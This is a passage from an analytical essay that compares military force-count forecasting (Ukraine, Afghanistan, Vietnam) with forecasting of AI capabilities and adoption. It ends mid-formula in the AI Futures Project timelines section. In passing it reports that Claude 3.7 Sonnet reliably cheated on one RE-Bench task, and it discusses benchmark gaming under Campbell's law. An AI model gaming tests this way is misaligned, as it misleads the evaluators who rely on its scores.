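which implies that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If the soldiers are equally good, 900,000 will wipe out 209,000 and lose only about 25,000 of their own. For the smaller army to fight to a draw, each of its soldiers would have to be (900/209)² ≈ 18.5 times as effective as an opponent. Few people would credit morale with an effect that large, so anyone who reasons this way will feel safe in ignoring morale.

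However, the forecast depends heavily on which troops are counted. Strachan notes that the Financial Times put the Russian force on the border at 175,000. In the equation, that force loses to 209,000 equally good defenders, about 114,000 of whom survive. This second calculation overstates Ukraine's strength, since its 209,000 was also a paper strength and not all of them could fight at once. But it shows that part of the prewar mistake was a bad count. Russia could not bring most of its army to the battle, and 175,000 soldiers were too few for a front of about 1,000 kilometres.

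Strachan also says that Russia never gained even a local advantage of three to one, the traditional requirement for an attack. But according to a report that The Republic of Agora (2022) reposted, much of whose source material could not be published, Russian deception produced an advantage of 12 to 1 north of Kyiv. If that figure is right, the case against relying on counts is stronger, because Russia still failed to take the capital. The secrecy that made the deception work had also left Russian units unprepared.

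Strachan says the counts left out will, morale and intent, and he gives particular weight to the fact that Ukrainians were defending their own country. The analysts also paid little attention to what Ukraine's army had learned in eight years of fighting in the east. Western governments already had some of this information. British officers had been training Ukrainian troops since soon after 2014, but their ministry filed their reports under defence relations and never used them in its estimates of how Ukraine would fight.

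Renz (2023) defends the analysts in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, which answers articles that Cohen and O'Brien wrote in 2022. She denies that specialists were naive about numbers. Scholars have warned since at least the 1960s that equipment totals are a poor guide to fighting power, and after Russia seized Crimea, several experts on the country cautioned against exaggerating the strength of its army. Policymakers and pundits preferred the more alarming picture. Renz also denies that specialists all expected a quick Russian victory. She thinks critics confuse describing an army's strengths and weaknesses with predicting how a particular war will go, which is much harder. Morale and leadership vary with circumstances, and their combined effect on a battle is hard to work out even for someone who knows that they matter.

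War on the Rocks' *Strange Debacle* (2022) defends the analysts on different grounds. It argues that the Russian plan of attack broke with Russia's own doctrine and exercises and had no single commander, so a careful student of the Russian army would have expected a more competent attack. Later events also gave the counts some support. The analyst Michael Kofman observes in *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics* that the war began to follow the usual patterns of large conventional wars after the first month. By October 2024 Russia held 18% of Ukraine, and an article in The National Interest said that future historians would call Russia the winner if the war ended then.

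Cohen and O'Brien anticipated much of this. They argue that poor logistics and columns exposed to ambush would have hurt Russia under almost any plan, and they found no sign that Russian generals had objected to the plan they were given. They reply to the claim that war is unpredictable by saying that analysts who believed this should have sounded less sure, which is the most convincing point on either side. Renz is right that no method could have predicted the course of the fighting, but a forecaster who accepts her argument has to give Ukraine a substantial chance instead of predicting a near-certain Russian victory.

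### Afghanistan in 2021

Six months before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials made a similar mistake with the opposite result. On 8 July 2021 President Joe Biden contrasted 300,000 well-equipped Afghan government troops with about 75,000 Taliban fighters. On 11 August a US official told Reuters that the Taliban might take Kabul within 90 days. They entered it on 15 August, after taking many places on the way without a fight.

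Afghan troops outnumbered the Taliban 4 to 1 but collapsed, while Ukrainian troops held even though Russian troops outnumbered them 4.3 to 1. Both forecasts left out the will to fight. Leaving out an important factor doesn't produce a constant bias that a fixed discount can remove. A forecaster who learned from Kabul to rate a Western-backed defender at, say, a quarter of its nominal strength would have made the error about Kyiv worse.

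The larger army did worse than expected in both cases, so a rule of always lowering the favourite's odds slightly would have improved both forecasts. But a reduction large enough to predict the fall of Kabul would make the larger army the likely loser in every forecast, which would be wrong in most wars.

Willpower is also only part of the explanation for Afghanistan. The official figure of 300,000 included "ghost" soldiers, who existed only on the payroll so that someone could collect their wages. As in Ukraine, the number of people ready to fight on the day was well below the official figure, and a forecaster could have found part of that gap by counting more carefully.

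### How well capability measures pick winners

Two cases are too few to show how often counts mislead, especially when critics chose them because the forecasts failed. Stephen Biddle examined the wider record in *Military Power* (2004) and concluded that the standard measures of military capability predict the outcomes of wars no better than coin flips.

Michael Beckley reached a less bleak conclusion in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He tested three measures by how often the side with the higher score won. Two were gross domestic product (GDP) and GDP multiplied by GDP per head. The third was the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, troops and military spending.

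| Measure of power | Share of 54 bilateral wars it called correctly | Share of 276 disputes it called correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% | 70% |

Beckley uses the third measure because GDP and the CINC are gross figures. A large, poor country uses most of its output feeding, policing and administering its own people, and has little left for a war. Suppose country P has 100 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, while country Q has 20 million who each produce $4,000. P has the larger GDP, $100 billion to $80 billion. Multiplying each country's GDP by its GDP per head puts Q ahead by 3.2 to 1.

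All of these measures did better than chance. The side with the higher GDP won about 37 of the 54 wars, and coin flips would match at least that many winners about one time in 200. The evidence that Beckley's own measure is better than the CINC is weaker. In the wars, it gave about four more correct predictions, and even if the two measures differed only on those four, luck would favor Beckley's measure in all of them one time in 16. In the disputes, it gave about 17 more, which is stronger evidence but still a modest improvement. Beckley's and Biddle's results may differ partly because they studied different sets of wars.

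Such tests may also understate how well counts predict who wins. A government that can see it is hopelessly outmatched will often give way without fighting, so the wars that happen are disproportionately those in which both sides saw some chance of winning. The outcomes of those wars are the hardest to predict from the balance of resources.

Brier scores show why forecasters should give a measure of this quality only modest weight. Giving the larger economy a 68% chance of winning each of Beckley's wars would score about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Giving it a 95% chance would score 0.29, worse than ignoring the economies altogether. Analysts made roughly this mistake before the war in Ukraine. The balance of forces was evidence for a Russian victory, but they treated that evidence as several times stronger than the historical record supports.

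A count of how past wars turned out would have helped them, because it can correct for overconfidence in a way that another count of tanks cannot. The National Interest cites a finding by Richard Ned Lebow that countries that started wars since 1945 lost 80% of them. A forecaster using that figure would have to check how Lebow defined starting and losing a war.

None of this shows that judging the intangibles works any better. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that Biddle sorted theories of victory into those based on numbers, on technology, and on how armies use their forces, which includes tactics, skill, morale and leadership. He found none of them empirically proven and described the predictive record of the last group as "poor" too. For example, one explanation of Russia's failure in Ukraine, which Cohen and O'Brien discuss,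 is that Vladimir Putin's security service judged the Ukrainians' will to resist and told him they would barely fight. Retired American generals such as Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling were more optimistic about Ukraine and were right. But after the event it is easy to find people who were right, and a fair test would also count the generals who trusted the morale of the Afghan army.

### How a proxy fails

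The counts in these cases failed for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help the others. The prewar estimates of Ukraine left out the will to fight. More precise figures on tanks would not have improved them, and forecasters needed other sources, such as the British trainers' reports. GDP and Russia's 900,000 troops were gross figures where net ones were needed. More counting does help there, because forecasters can subtract garrisons, ghost soldiers or the cost of feeding a population.

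The body counts were inflated because people were reporting under pressure. Independent inspectors can reduce that inflation if senior leaders want to know the truth. Mushen and Schroden describe later commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan who chose the measures that supported their message, which gives a false picture even though every number is correct. The national pacification figure had a different problem because it lost local context. An inspector who confirmed every hamlet's grade would have missed this, and the remedy is to keep the local grades separate.

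The psychologist Donald Campbell described the most troublesome failure in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. A unit that invents corpses only falsifies the record, but one that starts firefights to produce corpses has changed how it fights the war, even if its records are accurate.

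Campbell's example from education is especially close to AI. Around 1970, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, with pay based on the children's test results. The contractors taught the answers to particular test questions. The children did get more questions right, so a check of the marking would have found no errors, but the scores no longer showed how much they had learned. The Strategic Studies Quarterly reviewer fears that soldiers might similarly end up "winning the metric but losing the campaign".

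A constant distortion would not change a trend's growth rate, just as uniformly slow human testers would not change METR's doubling time. But Campbell's law predicts that the distortion will grow as more people come to care about the indicator. If the real value doubles every year and the distortion factor grows by 20% a year, the measured value grows 2.4-fold each year. After three years, the measured value would have grown nearly 14-fold and the real value eightfold, but the curve would still be smooth, so its shape would not reveal the difference.

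### How much of this applies to AI?

The comparison with tanks fits some AI indicators better than others. Computing power and investment are like counts of equipment, and a forecaster who infers capability from them alone makes the same mistake as one who judges an army by its number of tanks. A benchmark is more like a military exercise, because the model has to do the tasks. An exercise can be unrealistic, and whether success in it carries over to real work is a separate dispute, but it tests skill and coordination, which an equipment count does not measure.

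Benchmark tasks, such as programming problems, also stay the same as models improve. The Taliban, by contrast, could avoid the battles that the coalition was counting, which made a falling number of attacks ambiguous. The exception is work against an opponent, above all in computer security, where attackers and defenders will both change their methods as the other side's AI gets better. A trend in scores on a fixed set of security tasks therefore deserves less trust than a trend in scores on mathematics.

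A third difference favours the trend-followers, who have more data and can check their forecasts sooner. Beckley had 54 wars to work with, while Ho and colleagues had well over a thousand benchmark scores. An analyst who misjudges an army may wait a decade for the next comparable war, whereas one who misjudges an AI model's time horizon will find out within months if the test still has enough hard tasks.

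Pooling is also a problem for AI, though a milder one. A single capability index hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, much as the pacification figure hid differences between districts, but the underlying scores are usually public, so forecasters can check them. Reporting under pressure is more worrying, because developers publish many of their own results and have products to sell. Outside testers such as METR and Epoch AI provide a check that Vietnam's analysts mostly lacked, though it weakens when a company withholds evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's findings on risk.

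Campbell's law applies fully to AI benchmarks. Developers can train on material that resembles a popular benchmark, just as the Texarkana contractors taught the test, and the reward for a high score grows as the benchmark attracts more attention. Forecasters should therefore distrust a benchmark once it is famous, which is also when it has enough past scores that they may be tempted to extrapolate a trend.

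The military cases bear most directly on adoption. Whether a hospital uses a diagnostic program depends on its staff, lawyers and regulator, and the program's test scores don't measure their willingness. Forecasts based on those scores can be too early or too late, just as military forecasts erred in opposite directions in Kabul and Kyiv. OpenAI's researchers adopted agents that still failed at many tasks, while the company held back a highly capable security model. A rule that adoption follows capability after a fixed delay would have predicted too late a date for the agents and too early a date for the security model. Until a forecaster knows whether the people involved favour or resist adoption, test scores justify widening the range of adoption dates but not moving the whole range later.

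## The case for judging organisations and politics directly

Forecasters can study a technology's prospective users long before adoption figures exist. Those who favour this approach ask who would have to work differently, who would pay, who would answer for mistakes and who could block the change. They expect the answers to predict the timing of adoption better than test scores do, because institutions usually change more slowly than AI models improve.

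### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates three stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through the economy. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan split diffusion into two stages. Individuals first start using a product, and organisations and laws later adapt to it.

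| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | Products can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

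Benchmarks appear only in the first row. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan remarks that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

His historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have produced those gains much sooner.

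Some arithmetic shows why speeding up one stage does little while the others stay slow. If a stage takes a share f of the total time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use the example of medicine, where AI may accelerate drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. Then f is one third, and the process can never become more than 1.5 times faster, however capable the AI. Kapoor and his co-authors add that the trials could change too, for example if regulators accepted more testing by computer simulation. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely regulators are to do that, instead of treating the eight years as fixed.

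Use spreads more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous. In a survey of doctors that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a majority said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing over decisions, and a better model does not remove any of these.

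Regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because software companies face very little of it. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay of June 2026, divides their work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. Coding agents mainly speed up the building. The essay also looks at layoffs that executives or the press had blamed on AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic, and Snap cut about 1,000 after an activist investor demanded savings. The press linked 3,000 cuts at Intuit to AI even though its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with them. Layoff announcements are therefore a poor measure of adoption, but these cases don't justify the "won't" in the title, which is a forecast about models that nobody has built yet.

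In their latest restatement, from November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues say that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. In a conference talk that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan had called the framework correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. The 2025 guide argued that external limits would hold even then, but acknowledged in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research therefore matters to this camp as well as to forecasters who rely on trends.

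The argument works better as an explanation than as a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities, and they decline when critics ask them to describe 2035 or 2045. They point out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was strikingly accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects. This supports their view that capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, but it also means that a forecaster who judges institutions directly has chosen the harder task.

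### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a new way of fighting, an armed force needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change its recruiting, training and operations. This comes close to a rule for forecasting who will adopt first. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing routines, rich states will adopt it first. If it is cheap but disrupts those routines, newcomers have the advantage because they have fewer careers and habits to protect.

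The aircraft carrier shows why money and technical skill are not enough to make the best use of a new technology. Britain invented it in 1918 and in the mid-1920s had more carriers than any other country. But the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships and saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for them, as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. A forecast based on the number of carriers each country had in 1925 would have wrongly favoured Britain.

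The theory applies to drone swarms, which are large groups of aircraft coordinated by software. The financial demands are modest because a drone costs little compared with a fighter jet, but the organisational demands are heavy. A military needs soldiers who understand algorithms, and it has to accept that swarms may make its most expensive ships and aircraft obsolete, including those on which many senior officers built their careers. The theory predicts that leading militaries will adopt swarms slowly even if the swarms work well, and that poorer forces may overtake them. But it predicts that rich militaries will quickly adopt software that identifies objects in drone video, because it speeds up work their analysts already do.

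Recent evidence fits this prediction. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) draws on its author's service as an army aviation officer and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian forces and the defence industry. It finds that AI's role in intelligence analysis and decision support is growing, but that physical autonomous systems such as drones could be harder to spread. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also blames institutions rather than technology for slow American adoption. He treats Ukraine as a separate, wartime system of adoption, which points to a difficulty for forecasters, because an organisation's capacity to change is not constant. A forecast based on Ukraine's peacetime habits would probably have predicted much slower adoption than actually occurred.

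Horowitz himself compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. *Engines of Power*, a study of electricity and AI, argues that militaries adopt such general-purpose technologies late, and that the advantage goes to those with a strong industrial base in the technology. On that view, narrower technologies spread according to how well they fit a military's culture, money and organisation. Forecasters can use both ideas if they apply Horowitz's theory to one use of AI at a time. The theory can help them forecast when an army will field swarms, but the question of when armies will adopt AI is too broad for it.

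### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He was forecasting both capability and adoption, and his capability forecast was much more accurate.

About a year later, researchers at Stanford tested a program called CheXNet on chest X-rays and found that it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. The comparison covered one disease, and neither the program nor the radiologists saw the patients' histories, so it tested only a small part of a radiologist's job. Narayanan's slides nevertheless suggest that no known gap in AI's abilities explains why radiologists are still in demand.

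Radiology jobs did not disappear. Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast. According to Narayanan, projections show the profession growing for decades.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. The number a hospital needs is proportional to

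patients × hours per patient.

Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans and the rest advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. An AI tool that halves the reading time saves a quarter of their hours, so the same staff can handle 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 times as many patients. If faster service leads doctors to order a third more scans, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. If they order 50% more, it needs more radiologists.

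Responsibility also matters. Someone has to sign the radiology report, and a patient whose tumour was missed will want to sue someone. A forecaster in 2016 could have asked who would sign and who would be sued, and CheXNet's results would not have changed the answer.

The Mayo Clinic is one wealthy hospital, though, and it may have hired radiologists because it was growing. Nobody knows how many it would have hired without AI. Radiology, like Kabul and Kyiv, is also a case that critics picked because the forecast failed. Even so, it shows that employment can rise while AI is heavily used, and that a forecaster needs to say whether she is predicting AI use or employment.

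### What adoption surveys count

Adoption surveys are also proxies, and their results depend heavily on how the question is asked. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18% in November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question, and reached 22% by July 2026. A forecaster who joined the old and new series would see 12 points of growth in about eight months. Extending that growth in a straight line gives 40% by July 2027, compared with 28% using the new question alone.

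Other surveys produce much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) asked more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their companies. According to *High hopes*, an investment newsletter's summary of the results, 69% of the companies used AI, compared with roughly 20% in the Census survey around the same time. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so both figures may be accurate, but "the share of firms using AI" could refer to either one.

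Neither percentage measures how much people use the tools. In the executive survey, average use was 1.5 hours a week, and only 7% of companies reported more than five hours. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each assisted hour about 25% more productive (3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%). If that 25% gain stayed the same, doubling the number of users would have little effect on labour productivity unless the new users relied on AI for a good part of their work.

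Narayanan and Kapoor call this the difference between deployment and diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite this figure as evidence that diffusion is slow, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Some barriers to adoption are therefore design faults that a developer can remove in a single release. A forecaster who blamed users' slow habits would have expected the rise to take much longer.

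Companies have so far reported small effects from AI. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey estimated that it had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. This is what we would expect if AI is following the pattern of factory electrification, since companies buy the technology first and reorganise later. The same would happen if the tools were not very useful, and only trials of their effect on real work can separate the two explanations.

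The American executives surveyed expected AI to reduce employment at their companies by 1.2% over the next three years, while American employees generally expected it to create jobs. Staff who welcome AI because they expect it to create jobs may become less cooperative if cuts begin.

### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress

A conditional forecast asks people to assume a certain level of capability and predict what would follow. This separates their views about AI from their views about institutions, which an ordinary forecast mixes together. For example, suppose Ann thinks rapid AI progress has a 20% chance and would add 5 percentage points to annual growth. Ben gives it a 50% chance but thinks it would add only 2 points. If neither expects any gain without rapid progress, both forecast an extra 1 point on average:

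0.2 × 5 = 0.5 × 2 = 1.

An ordinary survey would record that Ann and Ben agree. But if new benchmark results convinced both that rapid progress was certain, Ann would raise her forecast to 5 points and Ben his to only 2.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) used this method with 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked how likely each was and how the economy would grow under it. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a summary by the same newsletter, reports that all four groups expected slow progress to bring essentially no acceleration in growth, moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and rapid progress to add substantially more. Only the AI specialists expected rapid progress to push growth above 4% a year.

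These answers support the institutional view, because most groups expected limits on growth even when they had to assume rapid progress. However, the answers are still opinions about an economy that nobody has observed. The newsletter suggests that the AI specialists may be promoting their own industry, but economists may have the opposite bias, because they know about earlier technologies that took decades to produce economic gains. People who expected rapid progress also disagreed widely about its economic effects, so better benchmark forecasts would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

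### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

To judge how an organisation will respond to a technology, a forecaster needs some idea of what the technology will be able to do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that economists often get this wrong by imagining a better version of today's tools. His main example is a 2024 paper in which Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate step by step:

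1. Large language models could take over or assist with about 20% of American tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Automation would be worth its cost for about 23% of those tasks, a figure that comes from a study of computer vision. The affected share of the economy is then 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.
3. AI would save 30% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour makes up about half of their total cost, so the total falls by 15%.
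4. Producing the same output for 85% of the cost is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1 = 17.6%.

The overall gain is 4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but he thinks that in ten years AI systems will be able to do tasks that current ones can't do at all. If AI could help with 60% of tasks and automation were worthwhile for 70% of those, the gain would be 0.42 × 17.6% ≈ 7.4%, about nine times as large, even with the same savings on each task.

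Earlier forecasters made the mistake that Erdil describes. In an influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation. Deep learning soon removed that requirement. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it did not mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. Interviews with law firms that year about their plans for AI would have revealed little about how they would respond to a program that drafts contracts.

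For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the human brain instead of a trend. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power and data to match the brain on most tasks but lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. Human researchers had used perhaps 10³⁰ by the time he wrote, at the upper end of his range. He assumes that the computation needed is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 factors of ten in between. If the total computation used grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it covers three of those factors, which gives a 3/15 = 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely,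 which he bases on little more than ignorance of where the answer lies.

Erdil's objection is damaging to Acemoglu, whose first two inputs describe the abilities and costs of existing systems. It is less damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, because Erdil's calculation leaves out how long people would take to adopt the new systems. But new capabilities can remove some of the barriers their argument relies on. An agent that learned a company's procedures by itself would save staff much of the work of learning to use it, though it would not change who is liable for a missed tumour. A forecaster who judges institutions directly should therefore separate the barriers that better AI could remove from those that only managers, courts or voters can remove, and use capability trends to shorten only the delays caused by the first group.

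The executives' forecasts can be used to test Acemoglu's estimate. Executives reported a productivity gain of 0.3% over the past three years, which is close to the pace he expected, but it reflects tools that already existed, so it is not enough to settle the argument with Erdil. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, twice what Acemoglu expected over a decade. Self-reported productivity is a rough measure, but if companies report a gain close to 1.4% by 2029, his estimate was probably much too low.

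## Ways of combining a trend with judgement

A forecaster who trusts both a measured trend and her own judgement must decide how much weight to give each. She can add her own estimates of delays to the date extrapolated from the trend, average several models, multiply the probabilities of successive steps, or pool two finished forecasts. The choice of method can change the forecast as much as the evidence does.

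### Adding judged gaps to a trend

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined this as a system whose agents would each finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The paper's "benchmarks-and-gaps" method estimates when AI systems will saturate a benchmark, then adds time for each thing the benchmark leaves out.

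The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of its seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On the other five, the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI system scored about 0.6. They set saturation at 1.5, about the score they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Moving the curve's assumed ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by only about half a year.

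A system that scores 1.5 has still worked only on small programs, with clear instructions and a scoring function it can consult at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the times can be added. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians, in months of progress at the pace of 2024, and the bottom row is the sum of these medians.

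| Gap | Lifland and Jurkovic's basis | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | Time-horizon trend | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Growth in code size on METR's tasks | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied tests or feedback | Loss of performance without repeated attempts | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | Overlap with earlier gaps | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
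| Skills specific to AI companies | Speed of fine-tuning | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Past falls in AI prices | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | Judgement | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each estimate also has an 80% range. Most of the estimates are lognormal, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. Lifland's range for large codebases was 0.5 to 18 months, so his median was √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months.

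The estimate of the gap for longer tasks comes closest to a measurement. At the midpoints of Lifland's ranges, a system that saturates RE-Bench has an 80% time horizon of 2.7 hours and must reach 89 hours to close the gap. That takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling. His full simulation gave 18 months. The three-month doubling time was also a judgement. The measured trend suggested about four and a half months, but Lifland and Jurkovic shortened it, partly because they thought doublings might speed up.

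The estimate of the gap for missing feedback is nearly all judgement. Lifland estimated that taking away repeated attempts would set systems back 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because repeated attempts are only part of the problem, and then by 10% to 50%, because a system that can manage huge projects will have solved most of the problem already. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to calculate the result and adopted its answer of roughly 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6, although the geometric midpoints of his three ranges multiply to about 4.

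Jurkovic's reasoning is harder to follow, because he settled on 3 months even though one of his calculations implied 6 to 12 and a comparison of tidy tasks with messy ones gave 7 to 15. The FutureSearch forecasters chose 18.3 months, partly because a system without clear feedback has to work out what dozens of people in an organisation want.

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for two of the gaps (longer tasks, and cost and speed) than for the other five. Lifland's medians for those two add up to 24.9 months and FutureSearch's to 26.2. For the other five, the totals are 17.6 and 48.4 months. Almost all of the 32-month difference between them therefore comes from the gaps with weaker data, and measuring time horizons more precisely would hardly have narrowed it.

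The simulation then converts months at the 2024 pace into calendar time. AI systems speed up research as they improve, so later months of progress pass faster. With m₀ for the speed-up at the start, m₁ for the speed-up that a superhuman coder would bring and x for the share of the gaps already crossed, the intended speed-up was

m(x) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^x.

If research starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and ends at 8.5 times, it should be running at 1.87 times halfway through. The code gave 3.06 because it didn't subtract 1 from the speeds before interpolating and add it back afterwards. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed the mistake, which had moved the model's median by about nine months.

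The simulation also draws the gaps with a positive correlation, because if one proves hard, the others probably will too. This mainly affects the extremes. The chance that all seven gaps fall in the fastest tenth of their ranges would be one in ten million if they were independent and one in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028, Jurkovic's gave 2027 and FutureSearch's gave 2032. To account for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, Lifland then moved his date to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033. A month after publication, Lifland revised his model, mainly to take better account of diminishing returns to research. Its median moved to March 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095.

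An adoption forecaster could add gaps to the list for regulatory approval and staff retraining. With this method, she has to write down what the benchmark leaves out, so a critic can dispute one item without rejecting the rest. But her date will be too early if she forgets a gap, and too late if she counts the same gap twice under different names.

### Mixing several models

A forecaster who doubts any single model can run several and give each a weight. If model i gives a probability Pᵢ that something will happen by a certain date, the mixture gives

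P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃,

where the weights add up to 1. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, the result is 53%. A mixture also preserves disagreement. If one model is sure of 2028 and another is sure of 2036, an equal mixture gives each year a 50% chance, whereas averaging the dates gives 2032, which both models rule out.

The AI Futures Project published a mixture of this kind on 16 August 2026, in an update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead. They were forecasting the "automated coder", the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their main model tracks effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They need outside evidence, which they call an anchor, to set how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

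The forecast was originally anchored to METR's time horizon and depended heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon would come faster than the last. In the 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, 20 doublings take 35 months instead of 80, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the later AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that governs this acceleration can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and relies on more direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

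The AI Futures Project has since added two anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a constant rate. The time until uplift reaches a target u* is then

t = d × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)),

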